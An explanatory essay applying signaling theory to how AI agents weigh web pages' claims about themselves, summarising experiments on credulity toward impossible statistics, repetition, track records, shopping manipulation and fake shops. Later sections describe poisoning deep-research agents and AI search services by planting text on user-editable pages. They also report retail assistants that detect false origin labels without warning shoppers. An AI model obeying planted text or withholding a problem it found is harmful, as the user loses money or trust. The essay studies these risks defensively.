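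Once pages have adjusted to a weight of 0.5, an agent could reduce its error to 1.33 by raising the weight to two thirds. The benefit of the lower weight therefore lasts only if the agent's developer keeps the weight at 0.5, as with the fixed rate of checking. The developer also needs a large share of the market, because owners won't change their pages for an agent that few customers use.

An agent that ignores a claim learns nothing from it, but, as Sobel notes, the sender can't deceive it either. Ignoring claims can be more accurate than believing them. In the hotel market with 30% credulous agents, those agents had an average squared error of 2.16, while an agent that ignored the pages and always guessed 2.5 stars would have an error of 2.08. An agent that decoded the claims would have an error of 0.09.

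Agents that refuse also affect the claims that other agents see. Suppose half of the agents are credulous, a quarter decode, and a quarter refuse and always estimate 8 hours. The maker of a 10-hour laptop now claims 13 hours instead of 12, because it has to offset the refusing agents' low estimate to get the average it wants. The maker of a 6-hour laptop claims 7 hours instead of 8, because the refusing agents already overestimate that laptop. Agents can still decode these claims, but they also have to know how many others refuse.

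The most harmful effect of refusal may be that it discourages honest owners from producing signals. The developer described earlier, whose tool works, spent 2 on worked examples to gain 6. That gain shrinks in proportion to the share of agents that ignore everything on the page. Once the share exceeds two thirds, the gain is less than 2, and the developer stops producing the examples if the other agents still demand as many. The agents that were willing to respond to the signal then lose it too.

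In *Organizing Data Analytics*, Alonso and Câmara (2023) describe a related problem inside organisations, where discouraging misreported results often conflicts with motivating people to run informative experiments. Similarly, a web shop is unlikely to pay for a durability test if agents will ignore the result. An agent can avoid this problem by choosing which claims to ignore. It loses nothing by ignoring "best quality" from a shop that wants every sale, but if it also ignores the shop's guarantee, it gives the shop less reason to offer one.

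## How language models weigh what a page says about itself

A researcher has to compare an agent's responses to true and false claims to find out whether it believes, discounts, decodes or refuses them. Take the earlier pool of 60 sound and 40 unsound pages, where the agent gains 1 from a sound page and loses 2 from an unsound one. Suppose all 100 pages claim to be sound, but the details they give or their owners' records offer some clues about which to believe.

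| Agent | Sound pages accepted | Unsound pages accepted | Earnings per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every claim | 100% | 100% | −0.20 |
| Believes half of them at random | 50% | 50% | −0.10 |
| Refuses all claims | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Uses the clues | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |

Trusting everything less reduces the agent's losses but never produces a gain. The agent gains only if it accepts sound pages more than 4/3 times as often as unsound ones. A test that includes only false claims can't distinguish an agent that uses the clues well from one that refuses everything.

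Clues to a claim's credibility can lie in its content (what it asserts, and whether that can be true), its style or its source. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein showed models web pages that contradicted one another. Signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone had little effect on the models, and a page's relevance to the question mattered much more. Later experiments varied content, style and source separately and found that some signs of credibility affect models a great deal.

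### Statistics that can't be right

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models respond to sound evidence or to any writing in the same style. They ran over a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. It then gave its own estimate. In the most revealing trials, an analyst disagreed with the other three sources. Pradhan and Goley measured the weight the model gave the analyst on a scale from 0, if the model's estimate matched the average of the other three, to 1, if it matched the analyst's.

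The analyst sometimes gave only a number and sometimes described a suitable method, with or without statistics. In some trials the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to 0.06 points would require about 8 million customers. In other trials, the analyst used jargon from an unrelated field.

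A plausible method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's view, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. The unsuitable jargon had almost no effect, so the models weren't influenced by long words alone. They responded to whether a passage read like competent analysis, but mostly not to whether its numbers made sense.

The models could often find the flaws when they were shown only the analyst's claim and told to review the statistics. All six named the problem with the confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified an impossibly high correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model found the third flaw, a p-value lower than the test could produce, more than 23% of the time. The models criticised every valid claim too, so an answer counted only if it named the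 specific flaw.

In the chat, models rarely used this ability. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read (all but GPT-5.4) questioned the impossible confidence interval in 12% to 29% of trials, and in about half to three quarters of those trials they endorsed the analyst anyway. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight. The other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Sonnet settled on 52% to 55%, more than four fifths of the way to the analyst's figure.

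Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo, to see whether it differed between valid and impossible statistics. The classifiers scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim stood alone, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the chat. This suggests that the models didn't check the numbers when they had several sources to combine, though more complex classifiers might have detected a difference.

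The researchers then tried to make the models more careful. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. They also tried telling models to check each source's statistics for consistency, and giving them a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows the weight the models gave the analyst, calculated from the paper's baseline figures and the changes it reports.

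| Model | No extra instruction: valid / impossible | Told to verify statistics: valid / impossible | Given the checklist: valid / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
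| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. This accurately describes the effect of the instruction to verify statistics, which lowered every model's trust in both kinds. Only Opus became much better at telling them apart.

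The checklist helped more than the paper's conclusion suggests, widening the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. Even a moderate gap can turn a loss into a gain. If an agent accepted sound and unsound pages at Opus's original rates of 68% and 67%, it would lose 0.13 per page in the earlier pool. At the checklist rates of 50% and 28%, it would gain 0.08. But a real agent wouldn't have such a checklist, because its developer can't know in advance what will be wrong with a page.

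### Names, track records and repetition

A claim's source can sway a model even when the claim contains no evidence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated this effect in 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables that described the same fictional person, building or product but differed in one fact, such as the person's nationality, and had to say which version was right. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

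All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable starting points if the names are genuine. On the open web, however, a name may be the page's own claim about itself, since any site can call itself a civil registry.

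Repetition easily reversed these preferences. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 34 points |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30 points |
| One table naming both accounts | 6 points |

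All the models switched to the social media claim in the first two cases but stayed with the government's in the third. A careful reader would count a second source if it hadn't just copied the first, and would ignore a duplicate. But a duplicate from the same account influenced the models nearly as much as a table from a second account, while adding a second name to the same table had little effect.

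Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. In a comparison between a government source and no source, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. The models couldn't reason before answering, so the experiment may understate what they can do.

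A source's name is only a rough guide to its reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) instead gave models each source's track record. They tested 13 models, most of them newer, on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two observers disagreed about which of two claims was true. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight.

If nothing else favors either report, the odds that the observer with the better record is right are 7/8 × 1/2 to 1/8 × 1/2, or seven to one. A model that picks the more likely answer should change its choice whenever the two observers swap records. Zhang and colleagues measure how much the swap changes the models' choices, without calling either answer correct. The table shows seven of the models.

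| Model | Identifies the observer with the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of changing the order of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 point | 44 points |
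| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 points | 8 points |

All seven models could almost always identify which observer had the better record, but some didn't use this information when choosing whom to believe. The order of the reports, which is unrelated to who is right, affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices far more than the records did. The other six models (three smaller Qwen3.5 models, Qwen3.6-27B and two InternVL3.5 models) either changed their choices by less than 9 points when the records were swapped or gave too few valid answers to measure the change.

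A model that ignored track records could still use other clues. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or shared an original source. Qwen3.5-27B also handled repetition better than the older models Schuster and colleagues tested. Its choices changed by 2 points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second person passed on the same report, and by 59 when that person had a separate observation. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to newer models alone.

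Instructions can also lead models to use a track record. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the facts by source added little. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

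This is more encouraging than the result for impossible statistics, because a general rule was enough and nobody had to know the answer in advance. But the researchers supplied each observer's record. An agent on the web would have to compile one from past purchases or other people's experience, and a new shop may have no record.

### What agents choose to buy

Shopping experiments show how such clues affect an agent's choices, though these tasks often have no single right answer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one product from each display of eight in a mock shop. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags.

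A "Sponsored" tag discloses that a seller paid for the placement, while an "Overall Pick" tag is an endorsement by the shop. Both tags test how the agent responds to a source. The table shows each tag's effect on a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, and the price change that would cancel out that effect. The figures for "Sponsored" follow from the paper's estimates.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
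|---|---|---|---|
| Picked with a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Picked with an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Picked with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price change that cancels "Sponsored" | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Price change that cancels "Overall Pick" | +92% | +65% | +138% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. Following the endorsement can be sensible if sellers can't award themselves the tag and the shop chooses carefully. It's harder to say whether avoiding advertised products makes sense, because every seller wanted the sale, whether or not it had paid for a tag, and theories of advertising as a signal predict that sellers of good products may spend more on it. A tag saying that only a few items were left had no clear effect on two of the models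 and made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

The researchers also tested style by giving an AI model one product's details and the sales of all eight, then asking it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the increase came from six of the 24 combinations of product and model, where the share rose by 9 to 24 points. In the other 18, the change was not statistically significant.

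Some of the new descriptions may have helped by making useful facts easier to find, which users would welcome. But only one seller rewrote its description at a time. If all eight rewrote theirs, their gains might cancel out, or their descriptions might become as hard to tell apart as those of the tools in the Amazon data market described earlier.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of AI agents with those of people. The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, in more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, an agent compared two products in an online shop and put one in its basket. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" below one product's title. Thirty people then each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

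The added sentences changed people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. A lower price changed it by 9.4 points, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. For agents, the largest effect among these four factors was more than 90 points.

Several of the sentences would matter to any buyer who believed them. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a better offer, and "This product cannot be returned" is a reason to hesitate. Others cited popularity, scarcity or a recommendation from experts. The combined result mixes responses to a claim's content, its persuasive style and its supposed source, so it can't be used to determine how much of the agents' sensitivity was a mistake.

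Human choices aren't necessarily the right standard. An agent that chooses the higher-rated product more consistently than people do may serve its user better. The agents' answers also varied much less than people's, partly because the researchers used settings that limit random variation where they could. A model that slightly prefers best sellers may choose one nearly every time, while 30 people with different tastes will split their choices.

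Price differences help distinguish a strong preference from a consistent one, so Buecheler and colleagues used them when testing seven models in 113,472 trials across two product categories. A higher price could offset even the sentences that won almost every choice at equal prices. The researchers also warn that a strong preference for the first product can look like indifference. If an agent always picks the first of two products and the order is switched halfway through, each product wins half the time.

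In *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, Sabbah and Acar (2026) found traditional marketing much less effective. They tested eight common promotional methods on four models, and only product ratings consistently influenced the models in the way they influence people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. This fits Allouah and colleagues' result for scarcity but contrasts with the strong average effect in Cherep and colleagues' experiment. A seller therefore can't assume that a phrase will work on every agent, but these results don't show that agents can tell which phrases to ignore.

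A user's stated preferences can outweigh many of these clues. Cherep and colleagues found that agents treated a user's instructions, such as keeping to a tight budget, almost as hard rules. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position and prioritise price reduced the effect of an "Overall Pick" tag, though the agents still favoured certain positions. Clear instructions may protect a user from irrelevant praise, but they don't help an agent decide which of two claims about durability to believe.

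Buyer agents showed a similar weakness in a larger simulated market, where Microsoft and Arizona State University had 100 of them deal with 300 seller agents. According to Sumsub (2025), the buyers tended to take the first offer that was good enough, and fraudulent sellers fooled them with methods such as fake reviews. Fake reviews test how agents respond to the apparent source of a claim, because the seller's praise seems to come from customers.

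### False labels and a fake deal

Commercial shopping assistants can also recognise a problem without warning the buyer. In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, a report from Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, Meyer and Harris (2026) examined Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. They looked for products that had "Made in USA" in the title or listing but gave the origin as another country or simply "imported". These products test how an assistant responds to a claim's content, and it can find the contradiction without leaving the page.

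Both assistants could detect such conflicts but didn't consistently point them out to buyers, according to Digital Citizen's *Study Claims Amazon and Walmart AI Assistants Fail to Warn Shoppers*. Alexa's answers also depended on how a question was worded. Baratta (2026) reports that Alexa said it had no access to the information when asked for products "Made in the USA", but found American-made products when the wording was changed to "in USA". It answered similar questions about goods made in China. PPC Land reports that the Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute reproduced the Alexa result, and that Sparky at first refused to judge how reliable such labels were.

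The researchers tested finished products, so the results may reflect the retailers' rules more than the underlying models' abilities. Meyer and Harris report that both chatbots described the lack of action as a business decision. Those descriptions are weak evidence of the companies' motives, because a chatbot can invent an explanation.

A shopper should treat a retailer's assistant as another sender, because the retailer earns money from sales and may lose some by questioning its own listings. If its assistant doesn't mention a problem with a label, that is only weak evidence that the label is accurate. An agent that works for the shopper has no such conflict, but it still has to read the whole listing and report what it finds.

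Slobodan Manic, who writes about websites and AI agents, reports the fake-deal experiment in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026). He tested nine models across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, and they bought a deal he calls obviously fake in 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

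This too is mainly a test of content, since the agent had to judge whether the deal was believable. The difference between Opus and the other models shows that language models don't inevitably buy fake deals. But a purchase rate alone can't show whether a model missed the warning signs or detected them and bought anyway, as Sonnet did with the suspicious interval. A rate of zero shows good judgement only if the same model also accepts genuine bargains.

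### Mostly discounting, and often by the wrong clue

In these experiments, models show scepticism mostly by giving less weight to whole categories of claims, such as those from sponsored listings, unnamed sources or analysts who use unsuitable jargon. When Pradhan and Goley told models to verify statistics, the models mostly trusted everything less. GPT-5 mini was likewise suspicious of true claims in the cheap-talk version of MixTalk. Models can still be highly credulous about claims in a category they trust, as they were about impossible statistics attached to a plausible method.

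There is less evidence of refusal. Claude Opus refused every fake deal, but this could equally have been good judgement. None of these experiments tested decoding in its strict sense. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' test of track records, where GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 responded strongly to a source's reliability. At least some models can therefore adjust their trust for good reason when they have the relevant facts.

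Page owners can exploit an agent that decides how much to discount a page's claims by their style. If a plausible method and precise figures increase the agent's trust nearly as much when the figures are impossible, the owner of an unsound page has good reason to add them, and this style may soon be little evidence that a page is reliable. A discount based on past accuracy is harder to exploit, because a good record takes time to build.

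## How adversarial pages change what a claim is worth

Some unverifiable claims are credible because a false one would cause trouble for the page's owner. A shop that wrongly describes its scissors as left-handed has to handle the returns, and a developer who misdescribes a tool may have to pay for every failed call. An *adversarial page* is one whose owner gains when the agent's user loses. Its owner has no reason to avoid disappointing users and can copy whatever honest pages say.

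TechSpot describes cloned websites of the retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm that took orders, delivered nothing and stole buyers' payment details. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found links to the clones in ChatGPT's shopping results. A clone's owner can copy the original shop's guarantee and refund policy along with its product descriptions, because the owner will never honour those promises.

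### How many copies a claim can survive

Suppose 900 honest pages make the same claim, and the agent gains 1 by using an honest page and loses 9 by using an adversarial one. With *L* = 9, the earlier limit of 1/(1 + *L*) is 10% of claimants, so the agent should stop acting on the claim once more than 100 adversarial pages also make it.

Theft can make *L* much larger. A user who saves a few dollars at an unfamiliar shop may lose hundreds if the shop steals their card details. If *L* is 99, the limit is 1%, and ten adversarial copies alongside 900 honest pages exceed it. Honest owners can't solve this by agreeing on a new phrase, because adversaries can copy that too.

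### When anyone can set up an adversarial page

Suppose an adversarial page costs its owner *k* = 2 to set up and brings in *g* = 20 if the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts every page that makes the claim, each adversarial page earns its owner 18, so more of them appear. Once they make up more than 10% of the pages making the claim, the agent does better by declining every page that makes it. But then each new adversarial page loses its owner 2, so fraudsters stop making them.

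In equilibrium, exactly 10% of claimants are adversarial, which leaves the agent indifferent between accepting and declining. It accepts each claimant with a probability *a* that leaves fraudsters indifferent about entering:

*ag* = *k*, so *a* = *k*/*g*.

Here the agent accepts 10% of claims. If new tools cut *k* to 0.2, it accepts only 1%.

This loss also affects honest pages, because the agent can't tell them from the copies. When *k* is 2, the agent uses 90 of the 900 honest pages and 10 of the 100 adversarial ones. It gains 90 from the honest pages and loses 90 from the adversarial ones, so the claim is worth nothing to the agent, even though 90% of the pages that make it are honest.

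| Cost of an adversarial page | Adversarial pages | Claims the agent accepts | Honest pages it uses, out of 900 | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 1% | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 450 | 0 |
| 19 | 100 | 95% | 855 | 0 |
| more than 20 | 0 | 100% | 900 | 900 |

In this model, cheaper pages make the agent more reluctant, which hurts honest owners, but they don't lead to more adversarial pages. Raising the cost of a page from 0.2 to 19 helps honest owners greatly, but the agent gains nothing until the cost exceeds 20 and fraudsters stop making pages.

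Honest owners may also close their pages. Suppose an honest page costs 1 to maintain and earns its owner 6 if the agent accepts it. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the page earns 0.6 on average, so the owner is better off closing it. Closing it doesn't raise the acceptance rate for the owners who stay, because that rate depends only on *k* and *g*. If all honest owners face the same costs, they will all leave.

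These results depend on free entry. A single fraudster who controlled every copy would stop at 99 pages, because the agent would still accept them all and the fraudster would earn 1,782. When anyone can enter, newcomers ignore the losses they cause other fraudsters, and all of them end up earning nothing.

### What restores the claim's value

Suppose the agent can check whether a page is honest, and each check reduces its gain by 0.05. By the reasoning of the checking game, the agent is then indifferent between checking a claim and accepting it unchecked when 0.05/9, or about 0.6%, of claimants are adversarial, which is about five pages beside the 900 honest ones. The agent checks 90% of claims, so an adversarial page has the same 10% chance of success as before. But honest pages pass the check, so the agent now uses all 900, and its net gain is about 855. If *k* falls to 0.2, the agent has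 to check 99% of claims, but its net gain stays the same.

The check has to be accurate, though. If *k* is 2 and the check misses more than 10% of adversarial pages, those pages remain profitable even when the agent checks every claim, and fraudsters keep entering until the agent again gains nothing. Cheaper page-making tools lower *k* and so require a more accurate check. When *k* is 0.2, it can't miss more than 1%.

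The other remedy is to impose a cost that adversaries can't avoid. Suppose a marketplace takes a deposit from every seller, returns it to honest sellers when they leave, and keeps it if a buyer proves fraud. A successful fraudster gains 20 but loses the deposit and the 2 spent on the page, so any deposit above 18 makes fraud unprofitable. If buyers prove only half of all frauds, the deposit has to exceed 36. The agent can then accept every claim without checking, and honest sellers lose only the use of their deposit until they leave.

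Requiring a deposit for new pages does not deter fraudsters from adding text to someone else's page. A fraudster who breaks into an established shop's site or posts a comment in a respected forum benefits from a reputation that other people built.

### Why many pages can count as one

An agent might try to protect itself by looking for other pages that support a claim. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each independent page has an 80% chance of repeating it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One page that repeats the claim raises its probability of being true to 67%, and three raise it to 89%.

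Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one actor with an interest in the claim wrote all the pages the agent found, and would have written them whether or not the claim was true.

| Pages found, all repeating the claim | Probability it is true if the pages are independent | With a 10% chance that one actor wrote them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 78% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |
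| 10 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 52% |

Once about five pages agree, each additional page that agrees makes the claim less believable. Even if the claim were true, 20 independent pages would all repeat it only about 1% of the time, so it is more likely that a single author wrote them all.

AI search services may cite a website more often when it publishes more articles on a topic. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented six topics and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on the same website. They asked ten services five questions about each topic. The services cited the articles 24 times for the topic with one article and 128 times for the topic with 20. The topics also differed in other ways, so the number of articles may not explain the whole increase.

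Checking a claim against a second page can also fail if the same owner wrote both pages. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) describes a simulated attacker that added invented claims to a document and then created a second page to support them. When the system checked the claims against that page, it missed a substantial share of the invented ones.

Sources that repeat a false claim in good faith can make it look corroborated. In 2024, a researcher posted two fake papers about an invented medical condition, one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. ThePrint reports that within weeks Microsoft's Copilot called the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some scientists cited the fake papers too. An agent that counted those citations as separate evidence would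 have counted the same invention several times.

When several pages agree, an agent should count the people or organisations that could have known the fact independently, and consider how hard it would have been for one actor to produce all of those pages. One entry in an official register of hotel inspections can be stronger evidence than 20 enthusiastic blog posts.

### False claims and attempted instructions

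All the pages considered so far could influence the agent only by changing its beliefs. The fake deal in Manic's shopping test worked this way, since an agent that recognized the offer as fake had no reason to buy. Other adversarial text is meant to work as an instruction that the agent follows regardless of what it believes about the page.

The signaling model doesn't cover an agent that mistakes a page's text for its user's orders. The model assumes that the receiver always chooses the best action given its beliefs, so a receiver that distrusts a message can ignore it and do no worse than if it had never read it. But an agent that confuses the page's text with orders could correctly conclude that the page is untrustworthy and still act against its user.

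Being more sceptical of claims therefore isn't enough. Developers can also train models to put the user's instructions above any text they retrieve, and can require the user's approval before an agent spends money or shares private data. An attempted instruction is still evidence about the page it appears on. If adversarial pages contain such text more often than honest ones do, finding it should lower the agent's trust in the rest of the page.

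### Planted text in research reports

Deep-research agents run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied how much these reports depend on pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved were of this kind, and the same few often came up for different questions on a topic.

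The researchers then chose one frequently retrieved page for each system and topic, and added about 13 words to its search summary promoting an invented product or service. They did this inside the test software, so nothing false went onto the real web.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the system retrieved the altered text | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Reports that named the invented product or service | 31% | 37% | 22% |
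| The same, counting only runs that retrieved the text | 51% | 49% | 38% |

In a separate test, the systems read whole discussion threads, and the researchers altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports written after a system retrieved it still named the invention.

STORM and Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two thirds of the reports for which they had retrieved the text, but no system named an invented cryptocurrency more than 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so current models may be harder to fool.

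The researchers couldn't run this test on commercial systems without publishing false text, so they counted citations instead. Pages open to public contributions made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in those of OpenAI's Deep Research. Commercial systems may therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are, although a system can also use a page without citing it.

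None of the defences tested could reliably pick out the planted text. One filter looked for unusual wording, but the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so the filter would have tended to remove the honest ones. Reports containing the invented material also closely resembled reports written without it. The model of copying adversaries predicts this, because a good copy leaves little in the text for the agent to detect.

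Blocking all eight public-contribution sites the researchers had identified stops the attack on those sites. In Co-STORM, this lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still count it as a real loss, because the score poorly measures what first-hand experience adds to a report. Blocking a whole category of sources is a form of refusal that excludes honest contributors along with adversaries.

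After a draft of the study came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying such manipulation there, and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated the manipulation with 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

### An invented concept on real search services

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues posted invented articles on nine public web platforms about a made-up concept, a made-up product and an opinion on a familiar subject. They included distinctive details that they could trace, and questioned ten AI search services every day for a week. Eight of the ten, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity, cited the articles about the made-up concept.

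| | Invented concept | Invented product | Opinion on a familiar subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that cited the articles | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answers that cited them, once a service had begun to | 63% | 36% | 19% |
| Answers that repeated a planted detail, once a service had begun to cite them | 32% | 5% | 4% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited the articles and, for the other services, the days before they first did. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Neither figure shows that a service endorsed the invented content, since an answer can cite a page while doubting it.

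The effect was weakest for the familiar subject, perhaps because many people had already written about it, although the subjects differed in other ways too. If existing coverage is the reason, an agent is most vulnerable when it looks up a new brand or an obscure tool. Its caution will then hurt honest newcomers most, because they have little independent coverage to distinguish them from made-up ones.

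Where articles appeared often mattered more than how many there were. One article on a site that the services often cited became visible sooner than matching articles elsewhere, and 40 posts on the researchers' own website got no citations within a week. Favouring certain sites could protect an agent if adversaries found it hard to publish there, but ordinary users could set up an account and post with little or moderate difficulty on 15 of the 22 platforms the researchers tested.

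In the same study, a commercial GEO provider published 13 posts about another invented topic for $14, or about $1.08 per post, and one service cited a post within an hour. If an accepted post brought an adversary $20, agents would accept only about 5% of such claims under the free-entry model. The price comes from a single purchase and the $20 is an assumption, but posts are cheap enough to make free entry a realistic worry.

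A false page can still have influence after it is removed. The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, and at least one service was still citing the invented concept four days later.

### Fake shops and content farms

The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These shops impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold imitations. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that the sample was 6,795 answers.

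Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% made no comment and 9% warned the user. Small brands were affected most, which is consistent with the idea that a claim is easier to fake when few other pages discuss the same subject.

These rates can't be compared directly with the limit on adversarial claimants, because an answer may list several shops. If every answer listed five shops and each risky answer included one bad one, 3% of the shops Perplexity listed would be bad, compared with 1.6% for ChatGPT and 0.8% for Gemini. An agent choosing among the listed shops at random could tolerate all three rates if *L* were 9, meaning that a bad shop did nine times as much harm as a good one did good. If *L* were 99, only Gemini's rate would be low enough.

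Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives a lower rate for a more dangerous kind of page. The security company asked four AI services for the login pages of large banks and retail brands, and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. Even that rate may be far too high when following a bad link could mean a stolen bank password.

The number of pages made with little effort is growing quickly. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify found more than five times as many sites filled with low-quality AI text in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that traffic to these sites quadrupled. Monthly ad requests on these pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

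Many of these sites may only want visitors to see adverts, so they aren't necessarily adversarial. But their growing number suggests that *k* has fallen for everyone. Traffic grew more slowly than the number of sites, so the average site received at least a fifth less traffic than before. Free entry would have this effect, since new sites keep appearing while they are profitable and divide the visitors among more pages.

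### Google's spam policy

Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Its *Latest documentation updates* page lists this change, dated 15 May 2026, as a clarification that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

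Several of the policy's rules prohibit ways of gaining a signal without the effort or expense that makes it credible. They ban buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its ranking, placing content on a hacked site, and producing large numbers of unhelpful pages to influence rankings, whether people or AI wrote them. The last rule also covers setting up several sites to hide how much content one actor is producing, which can make that actor's claims look independently corroborated.

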